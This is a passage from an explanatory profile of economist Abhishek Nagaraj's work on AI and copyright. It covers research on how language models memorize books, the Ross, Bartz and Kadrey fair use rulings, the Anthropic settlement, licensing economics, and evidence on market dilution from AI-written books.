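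If the models were also trained on another collection of books, the study compares books that a model saw in one collection with books that it saw in two, and its estimates of what access to a book's text adds are too low. That could explain why Llama 70B, Claude and Gemini had higher average scores than the GPT models and smaller gains from Books3, but those models may just have been better at guessing names. Better web coverage of books from the Books3 years would make the estimates too high. It isn't clear which error is larger, so the exact percentages are a weak basis for negotiating licence fees.

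### How unevenly models memorize books

More direct measurements suggest that the average gain of one to three names per 100 reflects models retaining a lot of a few books rather than a little of every book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, looking for passages to which a model assigned a far higher probability than was plausible unless it had memorized them. Most of the models had memorized hardly any of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, compared with less than 1 percent of *Sandman Slim*, whose author was suing Meta. Larger models generally memorized more than smaller ones, and newer Llama models typically memorized more than older ones of similar size.

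The most heavily memorized books were often very popular, whereas Jia and Nagaraj found the smallest gains for popular books. Both findings can be true because a model may have memorized much of *Harry Potter* from the many places where the text appears, in which case one more copy adds little.

A controlled experiment supports the idea that repetition matters. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages into training data at random, some once and others up to 256 times. This is close to the ideal experiment that Jia and Nagaraj had described, although the models had at most 8 billion parameters. Memorization depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the dataset. When passages appeared only early in training, the model could later forget them. The effect of including a book therefore varies, and developers can reduce it by removing duplicates or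 adding other text.

Researchers have also become stricter about what counts as evidence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) criticise Chang and colleagues, among others, for relying on very short matches that a capable model might produce without having seen the text. In their test on Wikipedia, a model completed 7.5 percent of ten-token strings from its training data, but also about 1.8 percent of strings from articles written after its training. They therefore recommend always comparing training text with similar text that the model can't have seen. Jia and Nagaraj did use comparison books, an advantage over the original name cloze study, but they couldn't be sure those books were new to the models.

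Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing each of four Books3 titles with a book the same author published after Llama 3.1's training had ended. Meta had trained the 70B model on all four Books3 titles. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3 percent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. An average across thousands of books is therefore weak evidence about any one author's claim.

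Memorization also doesn't establish lost sales. Cooper, the lead researcher on both studies, separates three questions in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026): whether a model has stored a text, whether it will reproduce the text, and whether the copy could replace the original in the market. Jia and Nagaraj's evidence concerns only the first. Cooper wrote the note after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about a 2026 paper claiming that some commercial models could reproduce up to 90 percent of a book. The claim rested partly on matches as short as five words, which Cooper considers far too short to prove memorization.

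## His response to the fair use rulings and settlements, 2025 to 2026

A central question in the first American rulings on AI training was whether AI companies harm the market for the works they copy. Nagaraj discussed the rulings on a Berkeley panel in November 2025 and the wider litigation on a podcast in August 2026.

### Three cases

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the startup Ross trained a legal search tool with material from Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross's contractors turned thousands of headnotes into practice questions, and the software learned which passages of court opinions answered those questions. A district judge ruled that copying 2,243 headnotes was not fair use.

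On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit affirmed Thomson Reuters' copyright win over Ross Intelligence. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, this was the first U.S. appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, by Montgomery-Reeves (2026), treats the dispute as an ordinary copyright case because Ross used Westlaw's headnotes for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross's tool returned passages from existing court opinions and did not generate new text, so the ruling leaves open whether training chatbots can be fair use.

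*Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, both decided in June 2025, concerned books and chatbots. Samuelson compares the rulings in Wolters Kluwer's *Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe?* Both judges found that training served a very different purpose from the authors' own and that copying whole books was reasonable for that purpose. But Judge Alsup held that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated books, whereas Judge Chhabria thought piracy made little difference to Meta's defence. Meta won only because the authors had not produced evidence of market dilution, the harm to authors from a flood of competing AI-made works. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, therefore summarises Chhabria's position as holding that training is usually not fair use.

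Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of a U.S. copyright case and reports that the judge rejected arguments that it was too small. According to Contreras's July 30 summary, the fair use ruling in *Kadrey* had not been appealed early, and a trial on other issues lay ahead. In November, Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reported that U.S. courts had still not settled the fair use question. Samuelson had told the Berkeley panel that settling it might take five or even ten years.

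### The market for training data and the home market

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences held the panel on November 10, 2025, while the Ross appeal and the Anthropic settlement were pending. In the transcript by Chayes and colleagues, Nagaraj says the question of market harm involves two very different markets.

In the market for training data, owners license works to AI developers, or could do so. Nagaraj gives the example of Disney, which has a well-developed licensing business. A developer that trains on Disney's films without paying may deprive it of a fee, even though a new AI-made picture of Mickey Mouse is unlikely to reduce demand for the original film. The home market, as Nagaraj calls it, is where the original work reaches its audience. A person who has a chatbot explain the plot of a J.K. Rowling book may feel less need to read it.

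He expects the results to vary with the type of media and technology. *Ross* is an easy case on this view, because the startup sold its tool to Westlaw's customers and some law firms switched to it.

Courts have treated the two markets differently. In *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, each side submitted economists' reports on whether a market for training licences existed or was feasible, but neither judge based his conclusion on them. Both held that authors were not entitled to control this market, so a lost training fee did not count as harm, however large it might be. Economic evidence can't easily settle whether authors have that entitlement. It can show what a developer would pay for a book, but the author loses that fee only if the law requires the developer to pay it. Evidence about the home market doesn't have this problem, because lost sales harm the author whichever rule applies to training.

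### Why a licence may cost more than a book is worth

Nagaraj told the panel that licensing is difficult because millions of people and companies own copyrights, and no established system exists for negotiating with all of them. AI companies say they couldn't identify the owners even if they wanted to pay.

Pricing is also difficult. Nagaraj sees no reason why a book's retail price should match its value to a model, which depends on how much high-quality text it supplies, not on how well it reads. Owners also want different things. Many academic authors have told him that they write so that AI systems can use their work for free, while other authors depend on being paid.

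A developer and an owner can agree on a licence only if

value to the developer − least the owner would accept > transaction costs

Suppose a novel would add $20 to the value of a developer's model, and the novelist would accept $5 for its use. Any fee between those amounts would benefit both. But if finding the novelist, checking who holds the rights and agreeing on a contract costs $100, there will be no deal. Now suppose one publisher controls the rights to 10,000 such books. Together they are worth $200,000 to the developer, and the publisher would accept $50,000. Even if the negotiation costs another $50,000, which is $5 per book instead of $100, the two sides still have $100,000 to share.

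Michael D. Smith and Rahul Telang of Carnegie Mellon University, the principal contributors to Part 5 of Lutes's volume, make the same argument there. They note that developers have mostly made deals with companies that control many works. The developer of Stable Audio, for example, licensed over 800,000 audio files from a single supplier. They consider it efficient for no deal to be made when a developer values a work less than its owner does, even before transaction costs.

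Nagaraj also told the panel that a work's value to a model depends on the other works in the training data. Large collections may therefore have a further advantage. A publisher that owns most of the gardening books, for example, could charge more than the sum of what each book would earn alone, which is bargaining power that individual authors lack.

The Anthropic settlement provides some evidence on how hard it is to find owners. Authors or publishers claimed about 91 percent of the more than 482,000 books it covered, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). However, the settlement offered about $3,000 per book, and fewer would probably come forward for $20.

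Legal uncertainty also holds back licensing. In NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, Umair Kazi of the Authors Guild says deals are still rare because the big AI companies are all in litigation over training. Judge Chhabria expected a market to develop if developers had to choose between buying licences and doing without books. The legal rule is therefore partly responsible for transaction costs, since nobody has much reason to build a licensing system for works that developers may be able to use for free.

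Patently-O's *Anthropic Settles the Authors' Class Action on Training Data* (2025) proposes a statutory or collective licence, similar to Jaffe's blanket licence but perhaps with a right to opt out. The licence would replace most individual negotiations, and the opt-out could accommodate authors with different aims.

Smith and Telang warn that if developers can use work for free, owners who now publish openly and earn money from advertising may move their work behind paywalls so that developers have to negotiate for it. Ordinary readers would then lose access too.

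### What the Anthropic settlement measures

Samuelson asked Nagaraj whether $1.5 billion might be a good investment for Anthropic if the books improved its models enough. He said it was hard to comment on the details of the case, but in general he thought the size of a settlement depends on how much the company could lose in court, not on how much the data helped it.

The amounts involved support him. Samuelson explained that U.S. law allows statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 for each registered work. For 482,000 books, that gives:

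| | Per book | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum | $750 | about $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Statutory maximum | $150,000 | about $72 billion |

The settlement was therefore about four times the minimum and 2 percent of the maximum. It was spread evenly across the books, although some must have been far more useful to Anthropic than others. Charles Graeber, one of the three main plaintiffs, told NPR that he was entitled to around $3,100 for each of his two books. Authors have to share the money with their publishers, and more than $100 million went to the lawyers.

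The settlement payment is for Anthropic's liability for acquiring pirated copies, not for training on the books, which Judge Alsup had already held was lawful. Under his ruling, a developer that buys a book can train on it without paying the author anything more. The developer would then pay only the retail price, which Nagaraj regards as a poor guide to the book's value for training a model.

### Crediting a model's output to single works

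An audience member asked about a publisher that would license its books to an AI company if the company guaranteed citations to them. Nagaraj thought citations were helpful but did not solve the main problem, because no model output corresponds to one training work. He compared the question to asking how much credit a book his daughter read at age six should get for her exam results years later, which he called "ludicrous".

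This doesn't conflict with his own research on the value of training data, because measuring what a collection adds to a model doesn't show which of its works contributed to a particular answer. Smith and Telang are less certain that tracing is impossible. Developers say they can't do it, but Smith and Telang write in Part 5 that it remains unclear whether the obstacle is technical or only the cost. They add that even if tracing worked, millions or billions of works could count as contributors to one output.

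Royalties calculated for each AI answer therefore look impractical. Nagaraj's objection is weaker against payments to large groups of copyright owners, because these payments would need only a rough estimate of how much each group's works contribute.

### Whether models lead readers to the original

Nagaraj reminded the panel that Google's scanning had increased sales of printed books, and suggested that a model "might actually make us more interested in the underlying work." This is possible, but the sales gain he cited came from old and mostly obscure books. Google also showed readers which book contained the passage they had searched for. A chatbot may recommend a book, but it can also answer without mentioning any source.

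Research on piracy suggests the opposite. Smith and Telang report that numerous studies have found that unauthorised copying reduces legal sales, though by less than one sale for each copy. They also cite research finding that the lost revenue reduces the quantity and quality of new work. The results probably differ from those for Google Books because a pirated film or album is a nearly perfect substitute for a purchased one, while reading a whole book on Google was inconvenient.

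A chatbot is usually a weaker substitute for buying a book than a pirated copy is. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria accepted Meta's evidence that filters stopped its model from reproducing more than small pieces of the books, and he called the claim of lost sales a clear loser. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* conceded that Anthropic's training copies had not displaced sales of their books. Neither case produced evidence that chatbots had increased sales, so Nagaraj's suggestion remains untested.

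Substitution is more likely for news. Smith and Telang describe a reader who asks a chatbot to summarise a newspaper's stories for the day and then sees less reason to subscribe. But a model can't have learned that day's stories in training. It would have to look them up when the reader asks, so a rule that covered only training would not prevent the loss.

### Evidence on market dilution since the panel

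An AI-written romance novel may compete with human-written ones without copying any of them. Nagaraj told the panel that this argument was fairly new and that the economic evidence for it was "scant at the moment". Judge Alsup had called the idea science fiction at a hearing, while Judge Chhabria thought that authors who could prove such harm would often win on the fourth fair use factor. Chhabria guessed that romance novels, gardening books and news articles were most at risk, and that famous writers would suffer less than new ones. In her article for Wolters Kluwer, Samuelson objects that Chhabria's analysis is one speculation after another.

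Better evidence has since come from a study by Imke Reimers, Nagaraj's co-author on Google Books, and Joel Waldfogel, an economist at the University of Minnesota, which NBER summarised in *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026). They used a sample of over 333,000 e-books, chosen to represent the roughly 10 million released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025, and all 479,000 books in eight subcategories since 2008. New releases rose from about 100,000 a month in 2020–22 to over 300,000 by late 2025, and more than fivefold in some categories, such as travel.

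Reimers and Waldfogel measured a book's quality mainly by how many reader ratings it had received, adjusted for its age. Average quality fell, and it fell most in the categories that grew fastest. But the 200th-best book released in a category in a given month was better than before, though they found no significant improvement among the top 100.

They also estimated consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond the price they pay. If the number of books had stayed the same while average quality fell, consumer surplus would have dropped by 13 percent. But releases grew from 3.6 million in 2020–22 to 6.7 million in 2023–25, and with that larger choice, consumer surplus rose by about 5 percent. At the peak rate of release, the gain would be about 10 percent.

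The number of new books has risen sharply, and readers seem to have benefited slightly. The effect on human authors is harder to judge, because NBER's summary gives no figures for their income. A book that would have ranked 200th in its category in 2021 might rank much lower today and earn less, even though the book now in 200th place is better. The number of ratings is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a book may get fewer ratings because readers have more titles to choose from.

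The results for different authors only partly fit Chhabria's guesses. Writers who first published after language models arrived produced a disproportionate share of the low-quality books. But many of them may have relied heavily on AI, so this doesn't show that AI-made books are driving out talented newcomers. Established authors have increased their output, especially in 2025, and nearly half of authors now use AI, so some of the competition comes from the people the dilution argument is meant to protect.

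Dilution also may not depend on training with the plaintiffs' books. If a model trained only on licensed and public-domain text could write equally popular gardening guides, requiring permission would not prevent the dilution. Proving that the training caused the harm would require comparing the sales of books written with each kind of model, which Reimers and Waldfogel's study was not designed to do.

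The Ross ruling gives the argument only limited support. Ross lost even though its tool never displayed Westlaw's headnotes, which suggests that competition can count against a developer even if the output copies nothing. But Ross was a direct rival built from one company's material, rather than one of thousands of new books. In October 2026, after the decision, Law360's *IP Notebook* still described the copyright theory about competition from AI-made works as unsettled.

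Nagaraj was unsure how AI would affect creative work in the long run. He recalled that computers spared animators from drawing the same image repeatedly and did not make animation less creative. But he thought AI might reduce the amount of original work, which would leave future models with less new material to learn from.

### The podcast and his work for a consultancy

Nagaraj is an academic affiliate of Charles River Associates. On August 6, 2026, he appeared on the first episode of the firm's podcast on AI, a series for lawyers, business leaders and policymakers. According to the firm's *Copyright in the age of AI* (2026), he explained why training, memorization, reproduction and market substitution are distinct, and why courts need empirical evidence to assess claims about them. The episode also covered how lawyers can develop such evidence.

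*Kadrey* shows why the distinction matters. Meta had trained on the authors' books, but the judge saw no proof of lost sales. The podcast summary also says Nagaraj's research is about memorization, which is closer to Sag's reading of the Books3 study than to the paper itself, which refers to performance.

His affiliation may give him a commercial interest in greater demand for economic evidence, though both developers and copyright owners hire economists. He does not appear to have published an op-ed, court brief or expert report on AI training. On the panel, he did not say whether developers should have to get permission or pay.
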